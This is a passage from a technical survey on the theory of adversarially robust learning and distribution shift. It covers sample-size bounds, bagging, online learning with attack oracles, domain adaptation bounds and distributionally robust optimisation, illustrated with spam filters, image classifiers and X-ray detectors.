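2. It lists every perturbation of every training example. The list may be infinite, but the learner keeps only one of any group of perturbations that exactly the same candidates mislabel. The dual VC dimension d* limits how many such groups there are.
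3. It applies boosting, which builds a vote by repeatedly adding a candidate that does well on the perturbations that earlier candidates got wrong. However the learner weights the list, some candidate is wrong on less than a third of the weight. After enough rounds, at least 5/9 of the chosen candidates are right at every perturbation on the list.
4. It thins the vote to a number of candidates of order d*.

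The final vote makes no robust errors on the training sample, and a set of about d·d* training examples is enough to reconstruct it. A predictor that depends on a small part of the sample and is also right on the rest is unlikely to do badly on new data. This gives a sufficient sample size of

$$O\!\left(\frac{d\,d^*}{\varepsilon}\log\frac{d\,d^*}{\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\log\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

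For linear classifiers, d* is about as large as d, but for some classes it reaches 2^(d+1) − 1. With d = 10, that is 2,047, which makes the leading factor 20,470 instead of 10. The method is also impractical because it runs RERM on the order of n^d times for n examples, or about 10³⁰ times when n = 1,000 and d = 10.

For the agnostic case, the learner finds the largest part of the sample on which some member of H makes no robust errors, and boosts on that part. The bound keeps the factor d·d* but grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, with extra logarithmic factors. *Realizable Learning is All You Need* (Hopkins, Kane and colleagues, 2023) later gave a more general method, a version of which covers robust learning. It takes an unlabelled sample, runs a realizable learner on every labelling of it that H allows, and keeps the output with the lowest error on labelled data.

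### Bagging

The 2019 paper suggested that practitioners try ensembles such as bagging, a method that Breiman introduced in 1996. Bagging trains many predictors on random resamples of the data and lets them vote. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, proved in August that this suggestion was right. The algorithm repeats three steps about d* + log(1/δ) times, up to a constant:

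1. Choose a random number t between n/4 and n − 1.
2. Draw t examples, with replacement, from the first t training examples.
3. Run RERM on them.

The majority vote of the results has robust risk of order (d + log(1/δ))/n in the realizable case. The required sample size is therefore of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε, as in ordinary learning, and no longer includes the factor d*.

The proof works for many RERMs together but not for a single one. We first fix one perturbation φ(x) for each input x. Tested only at these points, RERM is an ordinary learner with no training errors, so standard theory bounds its error rate. The bound holds for any φ, because testing at one fixed point per input cannot raise the VC dimension. We can therefore let φ(x) be the perturbation that the largest share of RERMs mislabel. The share of inputs for which half or more of the RERMs fail at that point is of order d/n.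 A single RERM has no such guarantee, because its worst perturbations depend on the sample that produced it and so cannot be fixed in advance. In the example with private points, every RERM fails somewhere, but no two fail at the same point.

Bagging also helps when the perturbation sets are finite. Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour showed earlier that if U(x) never has more than k members, a single RERM learns from about d·log(k)/ε examples. An ℓ∞ ball around a CIFAR10 photograph contains up to 17³⁰⁷² images, so log k is about 8,700. Montasser and colleagues showed in 2019 that proper learners sometimes cannot avoid a factor of log k. Proper learning is therefore possible in principle for digital images, but it may need thousands of times as many examples as bagging.

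### At most 60d leave-one-out errors

In September, *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) gave a shorter proof and extended the result to the agnostic case. Hanneke and Shaeiri obtained their results independently of Montasser. Their method, "binomial bagging", runs RERM on every subset of the training sample and combines the 2^m resulting predictors by vote.

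The proof starts with a sample of m examples on which some member of H makes no robust errors. For each example i, the vote is trained on the other examples and tested on example i. If some perturbation zᵢ in U(xᵢ) makes the vote wrong, this is a leave-one-out error, and zᵢ is its witness. The claim is that the number of leave-one-out errors, q, is at most 60d, however large m is.

**Many subsets lead to many errors.** Half of all subsets omit example i. If the vote of their RERMs is wrong at zᵢ, at least half of these RERMs are wrong there. Each witness therefore defeats the RERMs of at least a quarter of all subsets. It follows that, averaged over all subsets, a RERM is wrong at q/4 or more of the q witnesses. Let g be the share of subsets whose RERM is wrong at q/5 witnesses or more. These can be wrong at up to q witnesses and the others at fewer than q/5, so

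$$\frac q4 \le g\,q + (1-g)\frac q5,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad g\ge\frac1{16}.$$

**No single pattern of errors is common.** A RERM trained on a subset that contains example i is correct on all of U(xᵢ), including zᵢ. So if it is wrong at a given set of r witnesses, its subset omits the r corresponding examples, which is true of only a fraction 2^(−r) of subsets. For patterns with at least q/5 errors, this fraction is at most 2^(−q/5).

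**H can produce only a limited number of patterns.** By a standard result called Sauer's lemma, a class of VC dimension d can label q points in at most (eq/d)^d ways when q is at least d, where e is about 2.718. The patterns with at least q/5 errors must together account for at least 1/16 of all subsets, so

$$\frac1{16}\le\left(\frac{eq}{d}\right)^{d}2^{-q/5}.$$

The exponential term eventually dominates. With d = 1 and q = 60, the right-hand side is about 163/4,096, or 0.04, which is less than 1/16. The same holds for every d once q reaches 60d.

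This argument does not depend on the size or shape of the perturbation sets. It uses only a single witness from each set and the fact that RERM is correct on all of U(xᵢ) when it trains on example i.

Since the examples are independent draws from the same distribution, any one of them could have been the test example. The expected robust risk of a vote trained on m − 1 examples is therefore at most 60d/m, which is 1% when d = 10 and m = 60,000. To get a bound that holds with high probability, Hanneke and Shaeiri train one vote on each of many prefixes of the sample and take the majority of these votes.

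In the agnostic case, a RERM may be wrong even on examples it was trained on, so one half is not always the right threshold for the vote. The learner sets aside about a third of the sample and uses it to choose what share of + votes is needed to predict +. This removes the logarithmic factors in Montasser's agnostic bound. The table omits constants and the dependence on δ.

| Learner | Examples, realizable | Examples, agnostic | RERM runs, realizable |
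|---|---|---|---|
| Boosting (2019) | d·d*/ε, times a log factor | d·d*/ε², times log factors | n^d |
| Bagging (August 2026) | d/ε | d/ε², times log factors | d* |
| Binomial bagging (September 2026) | d/ε | d/ε² | 2^n, or n(d* + log n) with random subsets |

The counting argument also identifies classes that a proper learner can handle. The projection number of H is the smallest k ≥ 2 such that, for any finite collection of predictors in H, some member of H agrees with their majority wherever fewer than 1/k of them dissent. If k is finite, a proper learner needs on the order of (k·d·log k + log(1/δ))/ε examples in the realizable case. The spam filter with one cutoff has k = 2, because the majority vote of a set of cutoffs is the median cutoff. A class like the one with private points has no finite projection number.

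### How many times the learner must run RERM

In ordinary learning, a majority vote of three ERM runs achieves the best possible rate. Montasser proves that in robust learning, no fixed number of RERM runs is enough for every class. For every d, there are classes with d* = 2^(d+1) − 1 on which a learner that runs RERM at most d* − 1 times can have robust risk above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3, however many examples it is given. When d = 10, 2,046 runs may not be enough.

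In these classes, each perturbed input has a correct label and a list of at most 2^d − 1 predictors that mislabel it, and every possible list occurs. When d = 1, each list contains at most one predictor, and d* is 3. Suppose RERM has returned f₁ and f₂, and that we have two inputs, A and B.

| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | + | − |
| f₁ (on A's list) | − | − |
| f₂ (on B's list) | + | + |
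| f₃ (on neither list) | + | − |

Both f₁ and f₂ give A and B the same label, so they do not help the learner tell which of the two is +. The training data do not help either, because the construction contains many separately shuffled copies of these inputs and the sample covers few of them, so the learner can only guess. Adding f₃ makes the majority right on both inputs. In general, one input's list can hold up to 2^d − 1 returned predictors, so up to 2(2^d − 1) = d* − 1 predictors can be split between the lists of two inputs with opposite labels. One more predictor gives a vote that is right on every input.

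The lower bound applies to learners that access H only through RERM, and it is a worst case over classes. For linear classifiers d* equals d, so a modest number of runs is enough, and they can all take place in parallel, whereas the 2019 boosting method had to run in sequence.

RERM may be hard to run. In *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro show how to learn robustly using only an ordinary, non-robust learner. The number of calls to this learner grows with the logarithm of the number of perturbations per example, and they prove this growth is unavoidable.

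### Extra data and robust overfitting

The 2026 results seem to conflict with an earlier theorem. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that robust learning can need far more examples than ordinary learning, whatever the algorithm. In its model, inputs have p coordinates, and the classes + and − scatter around θ and −θ, where θ is a vector of length √p. The scatter is Gaussian noise of order p^(1/4) in every coordinate. One example is enough for an ordinary error of at most 1%. But if an adversary may change every coordinate by a small constant amount, any learner needs on the order of √p examples, up to a logarithmic factor.

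Suppose each input has 10,000 coordinates, each averaging 1 for class + and −1 for class −, with a standard deviation of 5. A linear classifier that uses a single + example as its weights gives new + inputs an average score of 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 2,600. Scores below zero are very rare, so the classifier is accurate. But its weights are mostly noise, and an adversary who may change each coordinate by up to 0.5 can lower the score by about 20,000. If the learner averages 25 examples instead, much of the noise cancels. The adversary can then lower the score by only about 5,800, so the classifier withstands the attack.

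The two results are compatible because the 2026 bounds concern the worst distribution, and robust learning can require many more examples than ordinary learning on a particular distribution even when the two have similar worst-case sample sizes. The VC dimension of linear classifiers grows in proportion to the number of coordinates, p, so with 10,000 coordinates the worst-case sample size is of order 10,000 for both ordinary and robust learning. Schmidt and colleagues' distribution requires only one example for ordinary learning and on the order of √p, or 100, for robust learning.

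The number of extra examples needed for robustness also depends on the distribution. In a second model, every coordinate is either 1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but rounding each coordinate to 1 or −1 undoes small changes, so a learner that rounds first needs only one example. Handwritten digits in MNIST are almost purely black and white, and Schmidt and colleagues needed far fewer of them for robustness when they added a rounding step to the network.

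In practice, adversarial training also tends to overfit. Schmidt and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR10 that fitted the training images almost perfectly even under attack, but it classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly, compared with about 87% of unaltered ones. Rice, Wong and Kolter found the same problem on four image data sets, with both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 perturbations, in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020). As training continues, robust training loss keeps falling while robustness on new images gets worse, a pattern called robust overfitting. This is rarely much of a problem in ordinary training of large networks. Stopping training early matched the gains of virtually all recent improvements to adversarial training, and no other single remedy they tried did significantly better.

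The 2026 bounds do not rule this out. They apply to votes, while adversarial training returns a single network. They also assume an exact RERM, because the counting proof fails if a predictor is wrong anywhere in the perturbation set of an example it was trained on, and a gradient-based search can miss such errors. A bound of order d/n is useful only when n is much larger than d, which is unlikely for networks with more weights than training examples. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest testing whether a vote of adversarially trained networks would reduce robust overfitting.

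### Tolerance

Before 2026, one way around the large sample bounds was to ask for slightly less. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance*, use two perturbation sets, with U(x) contained in V(x). The adversary may use only U, but the learner competes with the best member of H under V:

$$R_U(\hat h; D)\le \inf_{h\in H}R_V(h; D)+\varepsilon.$$

Usually U(x) is a ball of radius r and V(x) a ball of radius (1 + γ)r, where γ is the tolerance.

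The guarantee is only as good as the best predictor under V. In the earlier example of inputs at −0.1 and 0.1 with opposite labels, a cutoff at zero makes no robust errors at any radius below 0.1, but above that radius every predictor has a robust risk of at least 50%. Suppose the adversary's radius is 0.08. With γ = 0.1, the larger radius is 0.088, and the cutoff still makes no robust errors. With γ = 0.5, the larger radius is 0.12, and a tolerant learner may return a predictor that is wrong half the time.

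In exchange, tolerance made the sample size nearly linear in d. The best bound, from *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025), contained the term d·p·log(1 + 1/γ) for inputs with p coordinates. For CIFAR10 images and γ = 0.1, the factor multiplying d is about 7,400. Bagging removes this factor and needs no tolerance, so sample size is no longer a reason to accept the weaker guarantee.

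Tolerance may still be worthwhile because it can give a simpler predictor. The 2025 learner is "almost proper", meaning its output is similar to a member of H, whereas bagging may have to store and run thousands of predictors. However, Hanneke and Shaeiri note that some classes of VC dimension 1 cannot be learned by any fully proper learner, even with tolerance.

### The sample size for a particular class and perturbation set

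The 2026 bounds hold for every U, but a particular U can make the problem much easier. Suppose H contains every predictor, so that d is infinite, and the adversary may replace any input with any other. Only a constant predictor can then avoid robust errors, and in the realizable case one example is enough to choose between "always +" and "always −". *Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2022) adds a more natural example, in which inputs have infinitely many features and the adversary controls all but k of them. A learner can ignore the features the adversary controls and learn a linear classifier from on the order of k examples.

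When d is infinite, the learner may need to know U for inputs outside the training data. In one of their examples, the inputs form columns of three. The top input is always +, the bottom one is always −, and members of H may label the middle one either way. In each column, the adversary can move either the top or the bottom input to the middle, but not both. A learner that knows U can label every middle input correctly without any training data. A "local" learner, which sees only the perturbation sets of its training examples, has to guess in any column where it has no example. Adversarial training and bagging are local, so they have to guess too. This is consistent with the 2026 bounds, which require d to be finite.

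For the general case, the 2022 paper builds a graph whose points are all data sets of size n that some member of H labels without robust errors. It connects two data sets if they differ in a single example, and the two versions of that example have opposite labels and overlapping perturbation sets. For each connected pair, the adversary could present the same test input under either label, so the learner has to decide in advance which label to favour. The paper uses this graph to derive a dimension of the pair (H, U) that is finite exactly when H is robustly learnable. In the realizable case, the sample size needed is this dimension divided by ε, up to logarithmic factors.

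Montasser's 2026 paper proves that this dimension is at most of order d, which settles one conjecture from 2022. Another conjecture, that a newly proposed combinatorial dimension gives the optimal sample size for each pair (H, U), is still open.

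## Learning when the perturbation set is unknown

The learners in the previous section need to know U, at least around their training examples. Nobody can write down the set of all images that a person could not tell from the original. A developer may instead have an attack program, or a team of testers, that can produce examples of harmful changes. Wong and Kolter fit a set to pairs of original and changed images, but a learner can also use the attacks directly, without describing U. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, worked out what such a learner can guarantee under different kinds of access to an attacker.

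| Access | What the learner receives | What it can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect attack oracle | For any predictor and example, a perturbation in U(x) that the predictor mislabels, or a certificate that none exists | Low robust risk under U |
| Live attacker (the online model) | Attacks on the predictor in use, and afterwards the correct labels | A limit on the total number of successful attacks |
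| Imperfect attacker | The attacker's attempt on any predictor and example, with no certificate | A low error rate against this attacker |

Perfect oracles exist for simple cases, such as a set of rotations and shifts small enough to try one by one, or ℓ∞ attacks on a linear classifier. For neural networks and large perturbation sets, a perfect oracle is generally infeasible. Gradient-based search is an imperfect attacker because it can miss harmful perturbations.

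### Counting mistakes: the Littlestone dimension

All of these guarantees rely on online learning, in which a learner labels one input at a time and then sees the correct label. An opponent picks the inputs and labels, but some member of H must agree with every label so far. The Littlestone dimension of H is the largest number of mistakes the opponent can force the best learner to make. It also equals the depth of the largest complete binary tree with an input at each node and a label on each branch, where every path from top to bottom agrees with some member of H.

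If a spam filter's cutoff is a whole number from 1 to 1,024, an opponent can force the learner to make ten mistakes. The opponent first asks about a message scoring 512, which half of the cutoffs mark as spam, and declares the learner's answer wrong. That leaves 512 cutoffs, which the opponent splits in half again, and so on until one remains. A learner that always follows the majority of the remaining cutoffs never makes more than ten mistakes, because each mistake rules out at least half of them. The Littlestone dimension is therefore 10. If the cutoff can be any real number, the opponent can keep splitting forever, so the Littlestone dimension is infinite, although the VC dimension is still 1.

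### Learning from a perfect attack oracle

In the realizable case, the simplest algorithm, CycleRobust, needs only an online learner and the oracle.

1. Take the online learner's current predictor and the next training example (x, y), and send both to the oracle.
2. If the oracle certifies the predictor on this example, move on.
3. If the oracle returns a perturbation z, tell the online learner that the correct label of z is y, and continue with the updated predictor.
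4. Go through the training data again and again until one full pass produces no perturbation.

Some member of H labels every permitted perturbation correctly, so all the feedback is consistent and the number of updates cannot exceed the Littlestone dimension, written lit. The final predictor makes no robust errors on the training data. It also depends only on the few examples that caused updates, so the others act as a test set. Montasser and colleagues use this to prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ over m training examples,

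$$R_U(\hat h; D)\le \frac{2}{m-2\,\mathrm{lit}}\Big(\mathrm{lit}\cdot\ln 4+\ln\frac1\delta\Big).$$

For the filter with 1,024 cutoffs, 759 examples give a robust risk of at most 5% with probability 99%. The algorithm makes at most 11 passes, or about 8,300 oracle calls.

This sample size is wasteful for the many classes whose Littlestone dimension is far above their VC dimension d. The same paper gives a boosting algorithm whose sample size depends only on d and the dual VC dimension d\*, but the number of oracle calls grows exponentially in both. In the 2026 result, bagging needs only about d\* runs of RERM, and CycleRobust can carry out each one without knowing U. Montasser concludes that this reduces the number of oracle calls to a polynomial in d and d\*, times the Littlestone dimension.

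The guarantees are weaker without realizability. A simple weighted vote has a robust risk of at most twice the lowest in H, plus ε, so if the best filter has a robust risk of 10%, the learner's may be just over 20%. Removing the factor of two required a number of calls exponential in the sample size.

### Why the Littlestone dimension is unavoidable

Bagging reduced the other factors but not the Littlestone dimension, and the spam filter example shows why. Suppose half of all mail is legitimate and scores 0, and the other half is spam and scores 1,024. Spammers can lower the spam score to any value down to b. Legitimate messages can pick up bad words, for example from quoted replies, and reach any score up to b − 1. The learner knows everything except b, which may be any whole number from 1 to 1,024. A cutoff of exactly b has zero robust risk, and any other cutoff has a robust risk of at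 least 50%.

Now suppose the oracle always returns the misclassified version closest to the original message. If the learner tries a cutoff of 700 and b is 300, the spam can get through with any score from 300 to 699, and the oracle returns 699. The learner finds out only that b is at most 699. Each call gives the learner one yes-or-no answer, so it needs ten calls to tell 1,024 values apart. More training data would not help, since the learner already knows the distribution of the mail. With real-valued scores, no finite number of calls is enough.

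An oracle that returned the most heavily edited message would reveal b in one call, but the definition allows the oracle to return any successful perturbation, so the guarantee has to hold even when it returns the least informative one.

Montasser and colleagues prove a weaker lower bound for every class, of order log log lit, where lit is the Littlestone dimension of the class. This is enough to show that a class is robustly learnable from a perfect attack oracle exactly when lit is finite. The gap between log log lit and lit remains open for classes in general. For every class, *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* gives a lower bound linear in a restricted version of the Littlestone dimension, but its oracle uses the exact-in-the-ball definition of an error.

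Every class represented on a computer is finite, and the Littlestone dimension of a finite class is at most the base-2 logarithm of its size. This gives a limit of 32 mistakes for a cutoff stored in 32 bits. For a network with 10 million 32-bit weights, the limit is 320 million, which is too large to be useful in practice.

### Live and imperfect attackers

Some developers can observe attacks and respond to them. For example, the maker of a malware detector may later learn that the detector passed a malicious file, and send users an update. In the online model, the attacker knows the current predictor and tries to fool it by altering examples drawn from D. Each successful attack counts as a mistake for the online learner, so the learner suffers at most lit successful attacks in total. The attacker can change methods at any time and the bound still holds, provided that some member of H withstands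 all of them.

The filter with 1,024 cutoffs can suffer at most ten successful attacks, however long it stays in use. But the theorem doesn't predict when they will happen. An attacker can stay quiet for a year and then succeed, so it may never be clear that the last success has happened. The limit also depends on the developer finding out about each success.

A developer who wants assurance before release can test against an imperfect attacker. The algorithm sends fresh training examples to the attacker one at a time, and updates the predictor whenever an attack succeeds. It stops once a predictor has survived (1/ε)·ln(lit/δ) attacks in a row. With a Littlestone dimension of 10, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, that is 139 attacks, and the whole procedure needs at most about 1,500 examples. The quantity it controls is

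$$\mathrm{err}_A(\hat h; D)=\Pr\big[\hat h(A(\hat h,(x,y)))\ne y\big],$$

the probability that attacker A succeeds on a random example.

This guarantee depends on how well A finds harmful perturbations. If A returns every input unchanged, err_A is the ordinary risk. If A finds a harmful perturbation with probability at least p whenever one exists, the robust risk is at most err_A/p, so err_A = 5% and p = ½ imply a robust risk of at most 10%. But p is hard to estimate because it depends on the attacks that A misses. The proof also requires A to stay the same after release, and Montasser and colleagues leave open whether a similar guarantee is possible for attackers that adapt.

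### When the set belongs to a known family

A developer may have partial knowledge of the perturbation set U. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Uncertain Perturbation Sets* (Lechner, Pathak and Urner, 2023) assumes that the true set belongs to a known family, such as all balls of one norm with an unknown radius. These balls are nested, so the family is ordered from weakest to strongest adversary.

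Suppose half of all inputs are at −3 with label − and half are at 3 with label +, and an adversary can move each input by some unknown distance below 3. The learner can look for the cutoff that withstands the largest radius on its training data. That cutoff is zero, and it works for every radius the adversary might have. In general, the learner picks the largest perturbation set in the family for which some member of H makes no robust errors on the sample. In the realizable case, the true set can't be larger than this one, so a predictor that is robust to the chosen set is also robust to the true one. Lechner and colleagues prove that this method works without an attack oracle for every class of finite VC dimension, even if its Littlestone dimension is infinite. Their sample bound is exponential in d, of order d·2^d/ε.

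The argument fails without realizability. In one example, three inputs lie in a row. The left one has label + and makes up a quarter of the data, the right one has label − and makes up the rest, and the middle one never occurs naturally. A weak adversary can move only the left input to the middle, while a strong one can move either outer input there.

| Label for the middle input | Robust risk, weak adversary | Robust risk, strong adversary |
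|---|---|---|
| + | 0% | 75% |
| − | 25% | 25% |

The training data look the same in both cases, so no learner can always make the better choice. A perfect attack oracle solves the problem, and the number of calls then depends on the sample size instead of the Littlestone dimension.

Learning is also harder when the possible perturbation sets can't be put in a single order. In the example with inputs at −3 and 3, suppose one side can move 3.8 and the other 1.9, but the learner doesn't know which. The cutoff should be near 1 if the left side moves further, and near −1 if the right side does. Each cutoff has a robust risk of 50% in the other case. The learner can prepare both cutoffs and use a perfect attack oracle to see which one fails. The same approach works for any finite number of ordered families, such as balls in four different norms, each with an unknown radius. But if the two distances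 can take any values that add up to at most 6, no finite number of calls is enough, for the same reason as with the unknown b.

Lechner and colleagues also consider a learner that may abstain on altered inputs without penalty. It can use both cutoffs and answer only where they agree, so it abstains between −1 and 1 and needs no oracle.

If an attacker can use several perturbation sets at once, the predictor must withstand their union. A developer with a perfect oracle for each set can build a perfect oracle for the union by calling each one in turn. Montasser and colleagues' guarantees then apply unchanged, as long as some member of H withstands the whole union.

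### What real tests resemble

Most automated attacks on image classifiers are imperfect attackers, so withstanding one supports a claim of robustness to that attack only. In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026), for example, adversarial training on FGSM, a one-step gradient attack, made models more resistant to FGSM, which the paper describes as only one attack surface. Adversarial training also tends to overfit, so it does not by itself guarantee robustness on new data, even to the attack used in training. The survival test avoids this problem by using fresh examples.

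Learning from attacks is particularly attractive for security data. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) points out that norm limits correspond to visible differences in images, but that researchers have rarely examined whether they make sense for security data. Many security detectors are ensembles of decision trees, which have no gradients, so an attacker has to query them. CycleRobust and the survival test need only an attack's output, regardless of how the attack searches.

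Human testers can't issue certificates either, and they get better with practice, which violates the assumption that the attacker stays the same. The online model fits them best. It gives the developer an upper bound on how often testers or real attackers can succeed, but it doesn't give the robust risk at release.

It also matters whether testers label altered inputs that the developer sends them or search for inputs that the model gets wrong. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022) compares idealised versions of these two tasks under the exact-in-the-ball definition. For monotone conjunctions on uniformly random bits, labels of nearby inputs do not raise the number of bit flips that a learner can withstand. An oracle that either returns a nearby counterexample or certifies that there is none makes robust learning possible for common classes under any distribution, but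 real testers supply only the counterexamples.

*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) studies a situation close to the online model for image classifiers. A developer discovers new types of attack one after another and has a short grace period after each to update the model. The researchers trained a CIFAR10 network against ℓ2 changes, then fine-tuned it on each new attack alone. The table gives the network's accuracy after each stage.

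| Latest training | ℓ2 | Warping | ℓ∞ | Recolouring | Worst of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 69.7% | 2.1% | 28.4% | 44.9% | 1.2% |
| Warping | 45.5% | 54.5% | 6.1% | 42.0% | 5.9% |
| ℓ∞ | 70.5% | 11.2% | 41.6% | 63.5% | 7.7% |
| Recolouring | 66.5% | 3.9% | 29.6% | 69.0% | 2.5% |

The network learned to resist warping and then lost almost all of that ability. The online learner in the theory never repeats a mistake, because it discards every member of H that disagrees with an earlier correction. Fine-tuning does not keep the network consistent with earlier corrections, so the theory's limit on successful attacks does not apply to it.

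Mixing earlier attacks into each round of fine-tuning raised the final worst-of-four accuracy from 2.5% to 29.4%. Dai and colleagues reached 34.9% by also penalising how far an attack can move the network's outputs. Training from scratch on all four attacks gave 37.4% but took 61 hours instead of 27, which leaves a known weakness open for longer.

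## Distribution shift as a set of possible distributions

When a pneumonia detector moves to a new hospital, the whole population of X-rays changes. Researchers describe this as a move from a training distribution P to a test distribution Q, and look for a predictor with low risk under every Q in some set. That set cannot include every possible distribution. Michel (2021), in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, gives the extreme case, in which Q keeps the inputs but swaps the two labels, so every rule that was right under P is wrong under Q.

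### Three kinds of shift

We can split a distribution over pairs (x, y) into how often each input occurs and which labels go with it, or into how often each label occurs and which inputs go with it. Michel classifies shifts by which of these parts changes.

| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How often each input occurs | The label of a given input | A spam filter moves from a work mailbox to a private one |
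| Label shift | How often each label occurs | The inputs that go with a given label | A disease becomes rarer but causes the same symptoms |
| Concept shift | The label of a given input | How often each input occurs | A word is an insult in one community and harmless in another that has reclaimed it |

The mailbox example comes from *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020). If the change in the inputs is known, the learner can correct for covariate shift by weighting each training example by q(x)/p(x), its probability under Q divided by its probability under P. Suppose private messages make up 20% of the training mail and 80% of the new mail. Each private training message then gets a weight of 4 and each work message a weight of ¼. The correction fails if the training data contain no private mail to weight.

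Label shift can change what a prediction means even if the detector's error rates stay the same. For example, a detector might flag 90% of pneumonia cases and 10% of healthy patients. At the 34.2% pneumonia rate in the Mount Sinai images, 82% of the patients it flags would have pneumonia. At the NIH's 1.2% rate, only 10% would. The real networks faced more than label shift, since the two hospitals' images also looked different.

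Shifts can also be classified by what the model relied on. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) distinguishes diversity shift, where test inputs come from a region that the training data did not cover, from correlation shift, where a misleading association in the training data weakens or reverses in the test data. The pneumonia networks could exploit such an association between the hospital and the disease.

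### A bound for a known target

Sometimes the learner has unlabelled examples from the place where the predictor will be used. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, bound the error there. They call the training distribution the source and the new one the target. Let ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) be the error rates of a predictor h on each. For every h in the class H,

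$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le \varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\,d_{H\Delta H}(S,T)+\lambda.$$

The middle term measures how differently members of H can disagree with each other on the two sets of inputs:

$$d_{H\Delta H}(S,T)=2\sup_{h,h'\in H}\big|\Pr_S[h(x)\ne h'(x)]-\Pr_T[h(x)\ne h'(x)]\big|.$$

The last term, λ, is the best joint error, the lowest value of ε_S + ε_T that any single member of H achieves. Let h\* be that member. The proof compares h with h\*:

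1. On the target, h can be wrong only where h\* is wrong or where h and h\* disagree, so ε_T(h) is at most ε_T(h\*) plus their rate of disagreement on the target.
2. Their rate of disagreement on the target exceeds that on the source by at most half the divergence.
3. On the source, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, which happens at a rate of at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h\*).

Adding these up gives the bound, since ε_S(h\*) + ε_T(h\*) is λ.

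The divergence does not depend on labels, so the learner can estimate it from unlabelled inputs. In practice, researchers train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, and the more accurate the classifier, the larger the estimated divergence. The estimate needs a lot of data. For a class of VC dimension 10 and 100,000 unlabelled examples from each side, the theorem's sampling-error term still adds about 0.2 to the bound at 99% confidence.

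The divergence can also be large for harmless reasons. In the X-ray study, a network could tell the hospitals apart almost perfectly. For a class that contains such a network and a constant rule, half the divergence is close to 1, so the bound puts essentially no limit on the target error. Yet the Mount Sinai network did only moderately worse at the NIH.

A more basic weakness is that nobody can check λ without target labels. Suppose 30% of messages at both a company and a hospital mention pills, and the mail is otherwise identical. At the company, every message that mentions pills is spam. H contains two rules, "spam if it mentions pills" and "never spam". The learner picks the pills rule, which has no source error, and the divergence is zero.

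| Pills messages at the hospital are | Error of the pills rule there | λ |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0% | 0% |
| Legitimate | 30% | 30% |

The bound is exact in both rows, but the learner sees the same data in both and cannot tell them apart. Ben-David and colleagues treat a small λ as the condition for adaptation to make sense. *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation* (2015) finds the same three-part structure in many later approaches, including a last term that nobody can estimate without target labels. About two-thirds of the bounds in Redko and colleagues' table have such a term. *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (2024) replaces λ with the error that one domain's true labelling rule makes in the other, but this error also depends on target labels and is again 0% or 30% in the example.

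A few target labels help, and Ben-David and colleagues also study learners that use them by minimising a weighted sum of target and source error, αε_T + (1 − α)ε_S. This differs from the target error by at most (1 − α) times the sum of half the divergence and λ. If that sum is 0.3 and α is ½, the weighted error is within 0.15 of the target error. A larger α reduces this gap but relies more on the small target sample. In their tests on classifying product reviews, intermediate weights did better than using only source data, using only target data, or weighting all examples equally.

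### Guarding against a whole set

A hospital's software supplier may have no data from its future customers. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) replaces the single target with an uncertainty set 𝒬 and minimises the worst expected loss over it:

$$\min_{h\in H}\ \sup_{Q\in\mathcal Q}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}[\ell(h(x),y)].$$

*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the use of a set of possible distributions to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 asked how many newspapers a seller should stock when only the mean and variance of demand are known. Very different distributions can share a mean and variance, so a set defined by these two values includes many implausible distributions. Most current work instead starts from the training distribution P and allows limited departures from it.

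**f-divergence balls** let the adversary change the weights of existing examples. The set contains every Q with

$$D_f(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb{E}_P\big[f(q/p)\big]\le\delta,$$

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. With f(u) = u log u, this is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and with f(u) = ½(u − 1)² it is the χ² divergence. The adversary puts more weight on examples with a high loss and less on the others. It cannot introduce an input that has zero probability under P.

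**Conditional value at risk (CVaR)** instead caps each example's weight at 1/α times its original value, so the worst-case loss is the average loss on the fraction α of the data with the highest losses.

**Mixtures of known groups** let the adversary change only the share of each group. If any shares are allowed, the worst mixture consists entirely of the group with the highest average loss. Researchers call this version group DRO.

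**Wasserstein balls** let the adversary move examples. The Wasserstein distance is defined as it is for images, except that the optimal transport plan moves probability instead of brightness.

Suppose 90% of the data belong to a group where every example has a loss of 0.1, and the other 10% to a group where every example has a loss of 0.5. The sets based on reweighting give the following results.

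| Uncertainty set | Share of the smaller group in the worst case | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| P alone | 10% | 0.14 |
| χ² ball, δ = 0.02 | 16% | 0.164 |
| CVaR, worst 20% of the data | 50% | 0.30 |
| Either group alone | 100% | 0.50 |

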